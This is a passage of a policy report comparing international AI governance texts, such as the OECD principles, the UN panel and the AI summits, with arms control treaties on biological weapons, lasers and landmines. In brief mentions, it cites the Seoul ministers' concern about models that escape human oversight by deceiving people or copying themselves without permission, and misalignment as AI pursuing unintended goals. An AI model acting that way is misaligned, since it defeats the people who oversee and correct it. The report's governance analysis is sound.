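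OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that most of the first 20 organisations disclosed the use of AI through their policies or product design, but few used technical marks such as watermarks. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts, which the public can't see.

The OECD revised the questionnaire in May 2026 to deal with some of this. Several questions now combine checkboxes with space for a description, which makes answers easier to count. Organisations can also concentrate on the questions that fit their role. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* analyses the first 31 reports under the new version.

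The new version still has no outside check. It also has no question about which risks an organisation faces, and Saeri and colleagues criticise this omission. In their own study, they searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 percent acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. The sample leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not listed companies when the researchers drew it. Still, companies that choose what to disclose evidently don't choose the risks that experts consider most serious.

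### Whether transparency survives because it is cheap and vague

Transparency appears in nearly every text, perhaps because it requires little. A company can meet a vague duty with a web page, and a government can accept one without passing a law. If this explanation is right, easy kinds of disclosure should survive, while demanding ones should be qualified or dropped.

| Kind of disclosure | OECD, 2024 | UNESCO, 2021 | Resolution 78/265, 2024 | Hiroshima code, 2023 |
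|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Included | Included | Included | Included, where possible |
| Explanation | Where feasible and useful | On request, with human review | Included, no detail | None |
| Publication | Capabilities and limitations | Code or data in serious cases | General call for transparency | Capabilities, limitations and uses |
| Reporting to authorities | None | None | Users and outsiders report faults | Voluntary information sharing |

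The pattern supports the idea that commitments survive more easily when they demand less of developers. Notice takes almost no effort and appears everywhere. Explanation can be technically hard, and the OECD added its new qualifier to that clause but not to the one on notice. Publication survives mostly as general descriptions, which many developers already write for their customers. The EU requires a summary of training content, which developers would rather keep private, and none of the four texts contains a general duty of that kind.

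Vagueness explains less about which of these duties survive. Notice, the duty to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, survives best even though it is the most specific and anyone can check whether a chatbot complies. UNESCO's provision for a named member of staff who can correct a decision is also specific, and it could be expensive for a company with millions of users. Its inclusion fits better with the idea that governments accept demanding wording when it does not bind them.

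Reporting to authorities is harder to interpret. The explanation based on cost predicts that it would stay domestic, since a report may become evidence in a lawsuit or lead to a fine. But reporting also needs an authority to report to, and no international body regulates AI companies. It requires more detail, too, than a short list of principles has room for. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices that the designer of such a system has to make, including who reports, who receives the reports, which incidents count and how to enforce the duty.

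An international text could still call for each state to set up its own reporting channel, much as UNESCO's calls for states to ensure redress. None of the texts in the table calls for such a channel. The closest international practice is a private agreement, described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), under which Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other companies share information about threats and vulnerabilities with each other.

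A short questionnaire doesn't guarantee participation. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD's questionnaire takes an estimated three to four hours, although gathering the information and having lawyers approve it presumably takes longer. Yet Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to design the framework filed a report in the first round. Some companies may see a public statement about their safety practices as a risk.

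### The case for voluntary reports

Supporters of the Hiroshima reports can point to comparisons that were hard to make before. The revised questionnaire includes questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the 31 organisations build or use them. Of those 26 organisations, 20 reported specific ways of identifying the risks, and only eight described assessments of the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. A customer choosing between suppliers could ask the other 18 why they described none. The answers are still the organisations' own claims, and leaving a practice off the form doesn't prove that a company doesn't follow it.

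Writing the reports can also change how a company works. Several participants told the OECD that the exercise had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, but these companies volunteered for the scheme, so they are not neutral judges of its benefits. The same participants strongly opposed ranking the reports, arguing that it would penalise honesty. They have a point, since the company that admits most would look worst, but reports that can't be ranked are less useful to customers and regulators.

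The Hiroshima reports require little new work from companies that sell in Europe. OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports a French research centre's finding that 80 percent of the questions in the revised questionnaire touch on subjects already covered by the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. By the measure of depth, the framework is therefore shallow in Europe. But much of the information the EU requires goes to regulators, whereas anyone can read a Hiroshima report, including governments of countries without an AI law.

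Voluntary reporting may also lead to compulsory reporting. Saeri and colleagues describe how companies first reported on climate risks in inconsistent formats, then under a common framework from 2017, and later under mandatory standards. When Britain required listed companies to publish their emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8 percent relative to European peers. Because the cut followed a legal requirement, it supports voluntary AI reporting only if governments eventually make that reporting compulsory.

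Even if the current questionnaire were compulsory, the answers would mostly describe procedures. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, reviewed 13 AI providers and found that the public knows more than ever about how people use these systems but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are (AIhub, *Report on foundation model impacts released*, 2026). Finding out how common they are would require regular incident reports to an authority that publishes totals. So far, only domestic laws have begun to require those reports.

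## Safety testing, human oversight and scientific monitoring

Domestic laws on advanced AI require developers to look for dangers before they release a model, as well as to report incidents. EU law also lets a regulator examine the model and restrict its sale. International texts cover testing and human oversight too, but they don't give anyone comparable powers.

### What domestic law requires of frontier developers

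The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and then assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models itself. It can also ask developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine developers that refuse.

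California's SB 53 relies more on companies' own rules. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, what thresholds they use, how they respond to incidents and how far they rely on outside testers. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, but the law sets no risk thresholds of its own and gives the state no power to stop a release.

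China requires a security assessment for many kinds of generative AI service before their public release, although much of the testing concerns forbidden content. Britain has no dedicated AI law. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models for the government but depends on developers' cooperation.

| Domestic duty or power | Where it applies | Closest multilateral counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | EU, California | OECD: AI actors should manage risks throughout a system's life |
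| Test before release | EU, China | Council of Europe convention: states require testing "where appropriate" |
| Respond to serious incidents | EU, California | OECD: systems can be overridden or repaired |
| Let a person stop a high-risk system | EU, from December 2027 | OECD: same clause |
| Let a regulator examine a model | EU | None |
| Let a regulator restrict or withdraw a model | EU | Council of Europe convention: states consider banning some uses |

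The Council of Europe's convention is the only binding text in the last column. Its parties must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI they consider incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but a party that finds no need for either still complies.

### The OECD's override clause

When the OECD revised its recommendation in May 2024, it added a paragraph to the safety principle calling for mechanisms that let people safely override, repair or decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The 2019 version had no provision this specific.

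The OECD clause has several qualifiers. The mechanisms should exist "as appropriate", so an operator can argue that its system doesn't need one. "Undue" implies that some harm is acceptable. The three remedies are joined by "and/or", so a company might provide only one. The clause also doesn't specify who has to act, whereas the principles on transparency and accountability name AI actors. In its summary of the revision, the OECD describes the remedies as happening "by human interaction", but the clause omits those words, so an automatic cut-off might satisfy it.

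Even so, the clause goes further than the 2019 text. "Undesired behaviour" is a low threshold, since a system can misbehave without hurting anyone. The clause adds little for a company that runs a model on its own servers, because it would want an off switch anyway. It is much harder to meet for a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because the copies can't be recalled. The words "as appropriate" probably excuse that developer, although the clause may matter most for its models.

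This strengthening took place in a group without China, India or Russia, and the G20's annex still lacks the clause. The G20 has no procedure for updating its annex, which is a more likely reason than the size of the group. Nineteen days after the strengthening, ministers from 27 countries, including India, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, agreed at a summit in Seoul that a model able to evade human oversight could pose severe risks. They would probably have accepted the OECD's milder wording.

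### What the General Assembly encouraged in March 2024

The American-sponsored resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI encourages states to promote testing and risk assessment before deployment. It does not single out the most capable models. The United States negotiated it over several months without publishing successive drafts, so the public record doesn't show what other governments added or removed. The Global Digital Compact's facilitators later did publish theirs.

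In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government the results of their safety tests. His administration's resolution five months later required no one to report test results. Under the labels used so far, the commitment on testing weakened between the national text and the multilateral one. The multilateral version has lasted longer, however, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and the resolution still stands.

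In unexpectedly strong language, the resolution calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of AI systems that they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. All 193 members let this pass without a vote. No one is assigned to decide which systems it covers, so each government judges its own.

### The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

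Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including through loss of control, and said that developers of these models have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety. The governments' own commitments were looser. They promised to build "risk-based policies" that could differ with national circumstances, and the declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times.

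On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and supported rigorous assessment of new models before and after deployment. The group met with ten companies and did not include China, India or Brazil. In the chair's account, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), governments recognise their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken".

A larger group adopted much of that wording six months later. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), 27 countries and the EU recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. Promoting evaluations is a weaker commitment than ensuring they happen, and the Seoul version covers fewer models, but these losses are fairly small given that 17 more countries accepted it.

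Ministers in Seoul were also more specific about danger than countries had been at Bletchley. They named two kinds of severe risk: models that help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which risks would become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement. Leaders had signed a separate text the day before. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that ten countries and the EU supported it.

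*Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), issued in Paris in February 2025, has one short paragraph on safety. It commends the two earlier summits and notes "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement contains no thresholds and does not mention that governments had hoped to propose some by then.

*Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* (Hersey, 2025) quotes an early draft that promised "clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on those voluntary commitments. The final text dropped that promise, along with a reference to the work of the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. The organisers had weakened the text by 30 January, since a draft of that date, which Transformer's *Leaked* reproduces in full, already has the final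 wording on safety. Between that draft and the final version, they added a note limiting the statement to civilian AI.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's statement. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* cites a Times report that Washington had insisted the statement not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but covers the other two. France may not have seen the omission as a concession to Washington, since the summit's French head had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

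Britain had different reasons for not signing. EPC's *The Paris Summit* reports that a spokesman for the prime minister said signing was not in the country's interest. The government also complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. A state can therefore refuse to sign a text because it is too weak, as well as because it is too strong, and simple models of the least willing state leave out this possibility.

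In New Delhi a year later, the United States and Britain both signed, along with China and Russia. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, counts 88 endorsements and prints the declaration, which does not contain the word "safety". Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text. A draft of 10 February, attached to the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), differs from the adopted version only in spelling and minor grammar. If negotiators bargained over safety at all, they had therefore finished at least nine days before the summit's closing text.

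| Text | Severe risks | Testing | Thresholds | Main refusals or absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, loss of control | Mainly developers' responsibility | None | None among countries listed as attending |
| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | National security and societal risks | Before and after deployment, with outside evaluation | None | China, not in the group |
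| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Weapons, evading oversight | Governments promote outside evaluation | Governments plan to identify them | China |
| Paris statement, 2025 | None | None | None | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | None | Voluntary sharing of tools and benchmarks | None | No major AI power |

The texts became weaker as the number of signatories rose from 27 countries at Seoul to more than 50 at Paris and more than 80 at New Delhi. But Bletchley had about as many countries as Seoul, including China, and its text acknowledged catastrophic harm. Each host also chose a different subject. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, France wanted investment and public-interest AI, and India wanted wider access. If a host leaves thresholds out of the first draft, other governments have to ask for them, much as the United States left others to ask for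 the older principles at the G20 in 2026.

### The companies' promise to stop

At Seoul, 16 companies each committed to publish a safety framework defining the risks they considered intolerable. According to the UK government, they also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. No government there made a matching commitment. Zhipu, a Chinese developer, joined the companies' commitment even though China did not sign the ministers' statement.

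The companies kept control of most of the details. They would set their own thresholds, with advice from home governments "as appropriate", and decide whether a model had crossed one. They promised to stop only in "the most extreme circumstances", and a company would not have to stop unless it judged its own model's risks intolerable.

The commitment still had a deadline, the Paris summit, and outsiders could check whether companies had published their frameworks. California's law later required large developers to publish and follow similar documents. The ministers' plan for thresholds had the same deadline, but nothing from it appeared in the Paris text. At New Delhi, companies made another set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) lists among the summit's few tangible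 results. These covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages, but not stopping a model.

### How the UN's plans for a panel and a dialogue changed

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and recommended an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It also proposed an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and an AI office inside the UN. The Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted the same month, also includes the panel and dialogue. Drafts of the compact had included both since April, so those clauses can't have come from the report, although Fudan University traces them to it.

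The advisory body did not recommend an agency with powers to inspect or enforce, though it thought states might have to consider one if the risks became more serious. The experts therefore left inspection powers out of their proposals before governments could object to them.

Governments did weaken the panel's scientific role. Under the compact's zero draft, as summarised in CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*, the panel would conduct its own risk assessments, and government AI safety institutes would take part in the dialogue. Rev 1 turned the dialogue into an International Contact Group on AI Governance and extended the panel's work to other emerging technologies. Rev 2 reversed both changes. Digital Watch reports that the panel also lost its role in developing common assessment methods and measures to reduce risk. With shared methods, states could at least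 have compared test results across countries.

The 2025 negotiations on setting up the panel narrowed its work further. Under the zero draft, as ICC quotes it, the panel would cover AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, and would identify "model biases". By Rev 2 the panel was to synthesise and analyse "existing research" in one annual summary report, with shorter briefs as needed. It would therefore depend on what developers and academics had published, whereas a panel that had to find biases in models might ask for access to them.

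| Proposal | What governments created | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel that assesses risks and helps develop common methods | Panel that summarises existing research | Weakened |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year in the advisory body's report | Dialogue of up to two days, once a year | Weakened |
| International Contact Group, compact Rev 1 | None | Removed |
| Global fund, compact zero draft | Request for voluntary financing options | Weakened |
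| Independent Appointment Committee, resolution Rev 1 | None | Removed |

### Who would choose the scientists

Governments argued at length over the panel's membership. The March 2025 zero draft proposed a committee of 20 experts appointed by the secretary-general and a second body of 40, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Rev 1 replaced this with a single panel of 40, chosen by an Independent Appointment Committee. States would elect half of the committee's 20 members and the secretary-general would appoint the rest, according to a later CADE summary. Rev 2 dropped the committee less than three weeks later, after three readings listed in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Instead, the secretary-general would recommend a closed list of 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint.

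Later drafts changed the rules in both directions.

| Subject | Rev 2, 4 June | Rev 3, 24 June | Rev 4, 17 July | Adopted, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Maximum of two members | No limit | Per nationality | Per affiliation | Per nationality or affiliation |
| Governments' nominations | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
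| Text on AI governance for 2027 | Chapter in a review | Separate resolution | Negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" |

The safeguards for the panel's independence grew stronger while its scientific mandate stayed narrow. Governments that disagreed about AI policy could all see a reason to stop one country or company from filling the panel. The nominations clause was a partial exception, because the adopted UN General Assembly text provides for due consideration only of governments' nominations, whereas Rev 2 had also included "other nominations".

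The wording in the last row of the table changed much as "negotiate" did in the Geneva weapons talks. Rev 4 called for "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", but the final resolution provides for consultations to agree on "common understandings". Not everyone who wanted stronger AI rules would have seen this as a loss. Global Partners Digital had urged that the dialogue avoid outcomes negotiated only by states, fearing that other participants would have little influence.

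### What the panel and the Geneva dialogue produced

The Assembly created the panel without a vote but had to vote on its members in February 2026, appointing them by 117 votes to 2 with the United States opposed. Guterres said the 40 members had been chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the "nontransparent" selection and said her country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies", according to the Inquirer. The panel's lack of authority over anyone evidently did not reassure the United States.

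The panel published a preliminary report on seven subjects on 1 July. According to The Next Web (2026), the report finds that there are already more than 40 AI governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines, which are inconsistent and seldom tested to see if they work. Developers still carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. The panel called for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. Governments had promised at Seoul to promote similar measures but left them out at Paris.

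Five days later, governments, companies and civil society met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel presented its findings at the two-day meeting. According to IISD, it warned that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. The meeting was not due to produce a negotiated agreement. Under the 2025 resolution, each dialogue ends with a summary by its two co-chairs, which doesn't commit the governments that attended. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel, told UN News (2026) that the UN could provide the multilateral answer AI needs, but asked, "will its Member States move?" The second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will be the first to contribute to an agreed text.

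### Whether powers to inspect and stop disappear

The UN has a panel and a dialogue on AI but no inspectors. Governments cut modest functions from the drafts, such as common assessment methods and monitoring of voluntary promises, that might have made inspection easier later. They had no inspection power to remove, because the advisory body held back from proposing one and the compact's zero draft had none.

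Commitments to scientific study were also weakened. The panel lost its role in producing its own risk assessments, and its reports must be "non-prescriptive". Commitments to stop survived in the Assembly's call to cease using systems that violate human rights, the OECD's override clause and the companies' promise at Seoul, but no outsider could enforce them. None of the texts gives an outside body the power to demand access to a model or order its developer to act.

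There are reasons not to give a scientific panel such powers. Developers and governments may share more with researchers who can't punish them, and a finding about risk is more credible if the researchers have no rules to defend. A regulator also needs courts, staff and legal authority, which the EU has and the General Assembly does not. But a panel without access has to rely on published evidence, and the companies it studies decide how much to publish. National institutes can partly fill the gap by testing models themselves, but only where a law or a developer lets them.

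### Britain's proposal for a Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed putting AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
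- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first resembles the OECD's override clause without its qualifiers. The second would bring incident reporting, so far a domestic duty, into a G20 text. If "can check" means a right of access, the third goes beyond anything governments agreed at Seoul, but the phrase might mean only that developers may invite experts in. None of the four gives anyone the power to halt a model's training or release. Burnham has promised that the AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed standards before the Miami summit, which should clarify which meaning Britain intends.

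Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain also wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI bill, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Governments usually legislate at home before they negotiate abroad. A common standard would spare British developers stricter rules than their competitors face. But if Britain waits for consensus, the most reluctant G20 member can delay British law as well as the compact.

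That member may well be the United States, which persuaded the G20 to accept a largely deregulatory text in September. Enikos, a Greek news site summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies as obstacles to the plan, which it calls a "coalition of the willing". A coalition could keep the guardrail on independent checks by leaving out governments that reject it, as the ten-country group did at Bletchley. But most leading developers are American or Chinese, so without those two governments Britain would still need the companies' permission to check their models.

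## What arms control treaties show about weakened commitments

None of the international AI texts gives an outside body the power to inspect a developer's models. Governments also left inspection out of the 1972 treaty on biological weapons, and a later attempt to add it failed. But other arms treaties kept their most demanding clauses, usually because those clauses were narrow or the governments that objected did not join.

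### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. Its main clause, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers germs and toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective, and other peaceful purposes". The same work can therefore be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, and an inspector might find the same equipment in both cases.

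Britain began the process by proposing to handle biological weapons separately from chemical ones, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Its original plan, described in Asia Times' *Nobody is checking on bioweapons violations* (2021), would have required countries to declare relevant facilities and accept inspections by an international agency. In 1971, the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty only if it contained no verification. The United States and Britain accepted this condition because they considered Soviet membership essential. Tuzmukhamedov's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* records that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that August, and that the General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none.

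The United States gave up little under the Biological Weapons Convention, since President Nixon had already ended the country's offensive programme in 1969. The treaty required far more of the Soviet Union, which went on to run a large secret weapons programme. Tucker argues in *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) Compliance Protocol* that the convention could not prevent these violations because it lacked enforcement. Downs and colleagues would have expected this, because the Soviet Union had made a demanding promise and faced no punishment for breaking it.

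The lack of inspections probably helped the Biological Weapons Convention gain members, since a government that doesn't want biological weapons can join without letting inspectors into its laboratories. The treaty had 184 members by December 2022, according to UnHerd (2022).

### How the verification protocol failed in 2001

In 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a binding protocol to strengthen it, and talks began the following year. By 2001 they had a 343-page draft that still contained a lot of disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Toth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise, according to International Information Programs (2001), a US government news service. It would require countries to declare certain facilities, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations.

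*The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (Pearson, Dando and Sims) reports that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported Toth's text as the basis for a final deal. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He said the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would endanger national security and confidential business information. He thought no modification could fix it, so the other governments could not win US support by offering changes. Because the group worked by consensus, the talks collapsed.

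The members met again that autumn to review the convention. The United States proposed terminating the group's mandate barely an hour before the meeting ended in December, according to Frontline's *Verification woes*. The Arms Control Association reports that no other country wanted this.

Mahley had a point about verification, because a visit to a vaccine factory can't establish what its owners intend. Some analysts also thought the talks would have stalled anyway, since other governments were holding out for concessions that would have weakened the convention. The reactions don't show whether those analysts were right. *Deep Disappointment But Restrained Reactions to US Decision* (Rissanen, 2001) reports that China and India joined a collective statement of disappointment from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, but did not comment individually. As in Geneva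 in November 2026, because one party openly refused, the others did not have to show how far they would have gone.

Treaties negotiated by consensus can include inspections. Governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 by consensus, and it has 193 members and its own inspectors. Compliance was easier to verify for chemical weapons because armies kept them in large stockpiles that inspectors could count and watch being destroyed. The United States and Russia held the largest stockpiles, so each had a strong interest in checking the other.

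### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 the members of the CCW, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons, agreed by consensus to adopt a protocol on blinding lasers. These weapons could be as small as a rifle and blind people several kilometres away. They were close to large-scale production, according to the Acronym Institute.

The United States was the main obstacle to the ban on blinding lasers. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) describes the country's eventual agreement as a "stunning reversal" of a 22-year policy. During the conference, IPS reported that delegates still disagreed on whether to ban production and whether to include lasers that only dazzle.

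The adopted text of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Federation of American Scientists, 1995) bans the use and transfer of lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It allows countries to develop and stockpile these weapons and has no verification provisions. It also permits blinding as a side effect of legitimate equipment such as rangefinders, though armies must take feasible precautions against it.

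These limits made the ban acceptable to armies that used lasers every day for aiming and measuring distance. vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, an undated copy of the UN treaty record, lists 109 parties. No country is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since. The protocol may be only part of the reason, because an army can usually achieve more by killing or wounding an enemy soldier with weapons it already has.

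### Two agreements on landmines

The same conference failed to finish its work on landmines in 1995. In May 1996 it agreed by consensus on an amended protocol that restricts anti-personnel mines but does not ban them. The mines must be detectable, for example, and some must have self-destruct mechanisms, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*. An American delegate called the protocol "a significant advance", though more than 40 states had wanted a total ban.

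In October 1996, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997. Maslen and Herby (1998), in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, explain that two-thirds of the participants could decide any issue on which they could not reach consensus. Only governments that had already endorsed the aim of a ban could vote. China, Russia and India did not take part, though some of them attended as observers.

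*Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997) reports that the two-thirds majority rule affected the bargaining, although the chairman never needed to call a vote. The United States wanted to keep its mines in Korea and an anti-tank system that included anti-personnel mines. It later proposed a nine-year delay for some provisions. African states, about a third of the participants, opposed any exceptions and could block these proposals. Delegates also reasoned that concessions to Washington were pointless because they still wouldn't bring in China or Russia. The United States withdrew from the talks.

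Even without the most reluctant governments, the negotiators weakened some of Austria's clauses.

| Subject | Austria's first draft, 1996 | Ottawa treaty, 1997 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, production, stockpiling and transfer | Banned | Banned | Kept |
| Definition of an anti-personnel mine | "Primarily designed" to be set off by a person | "Primarily" deleted | Strengthened |
| Destroying stockpiles | Within one year, or two with a deferral | Within four years | Weakened |
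| Clearing mined land | Within five years, or seven with an extension | Within ten years, with extensions of up to ten more | Weakened |
| Prosecuting serious violations | States must claim jurisdiction over them wherever they occur | States must act only within their own jurisdiction | Weakened |
| Compliance | Some reporting | More reporting, plus fact-finding missions | Strengthened |
| Withdrawal | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with no exit during a war | Strengthened |

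The word "primarily" came from the 1996 protocol. The ICRC had objected to it because a government could claim that an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other main purpose. The longer deadlines were more reasonable, since a heavily mined country that joined might otherwise have broken the treaty through no fault of its own.

### What the landmine ban achieved

Representatives of 121 governments signed the Mine Ban Treaty in December 1997. Ninety-four members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), a report by the campaign for the ban. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

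The treaty may also have influenced countries that never joined. Abramson (2026) points out in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States long followed much of the treaty. It produced no new landmines, used them in only one incident, in 2002, and transferred none of the banned types until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. In December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that allows their use anywhere in the world.

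Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). This total is a poor measure of how well treaty members have kept their promises, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, and because it includes injuries from unexploded shells and bombs.

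The Mine Ban Treaty's membership has become its main weakness. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania filed their withdrawals in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, all citing the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains that each withdrawal would take effect after six months unless the country was at war by then. All five have now left, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines. Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so it announced that it was "suspending" the treaty, a step the other members declared unlawful. Three other countries have recently joined, and the treaty now has 162 members.

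The five countries that left the mine ban treaty might have stayed if it had included an exception for countries facing a serious threat. One government had proposed something similar at Oslo, but the others rejected it because they thought it would undermine the entire treaty. They kept a strict ban, so when the security of some members worsened, those members had to leave the treaty to use mines legally.

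### Explosive weapons in towns and cities

Nearly every army has artillery and bombs, so a ban on explosive weapons was never realistic. Ireland led negotiations from 2019 to 2022 on a non-binding declaration about using them in populated areas. The ICRC and many campaigners wanted armies to avoid using heavy explosive weapons there as a general rule. The United States, Britain and several allies resisted wording that might stigmatise weapons they considered lawful, and argued that the real problem was indiscriminate use.

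Ireland's draft of March 2020 called on governments to restrict the use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas. The final text, from June 2022, calls for "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons in populated areas when this may be expected to harm civilians. The final clause is stronger because it adds refraining and covers all explosive weapons. But "as appropriate" lets each army decide when to refrain, and neither version has a general rule that armies should avoid such use.

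More than 80 states endorsed the declaration in Dublin that November, including the United States, Britain and France, but Russia, China, India and Israel did not. Ireland could have published a stronger text without anyone's consent, but it would probably have lost the endorsement of several states whose armies' conduct it wanted to change. The negotiators in Oslo had faced a similar choice and let the United States leave rather than weaken the text.

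The declaration closely resembles the American declaration on military AI and the texts from the REAIM summits. All of them call for armies to use a technology carefully but don't require them to give it up. The effect of these texts depends on whether governments turn phrases such as "as appropriate" into specific orders.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Agreement | Can outsiders detect violations? | Military value | Countries with the weapon | Decision rule | Result |
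|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | Disputed | Few | Consensus | Total ban, no inspections |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Use, but not stockpiling | Low | Few | Consensus | Narrow ban |
| Landmines, 1996 | Often | Moderate | Many | Consensus | Limits on design and use |
| Landmines, 1997 | Often | Moderate | Many | Two-thirds majority | Total ban |
| Explosive weapons, 2022 | Use, but not always its legality | High | Nearly all | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Qualified restraint |

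The landmine agreements are the clearest test of the decision rule because they covered the same weapon and were adopted 16 months apart. But the participants changed along with the rule, and a two-thirds vote in a forum that included Russia and China might have produced a ban that both countries ignored.

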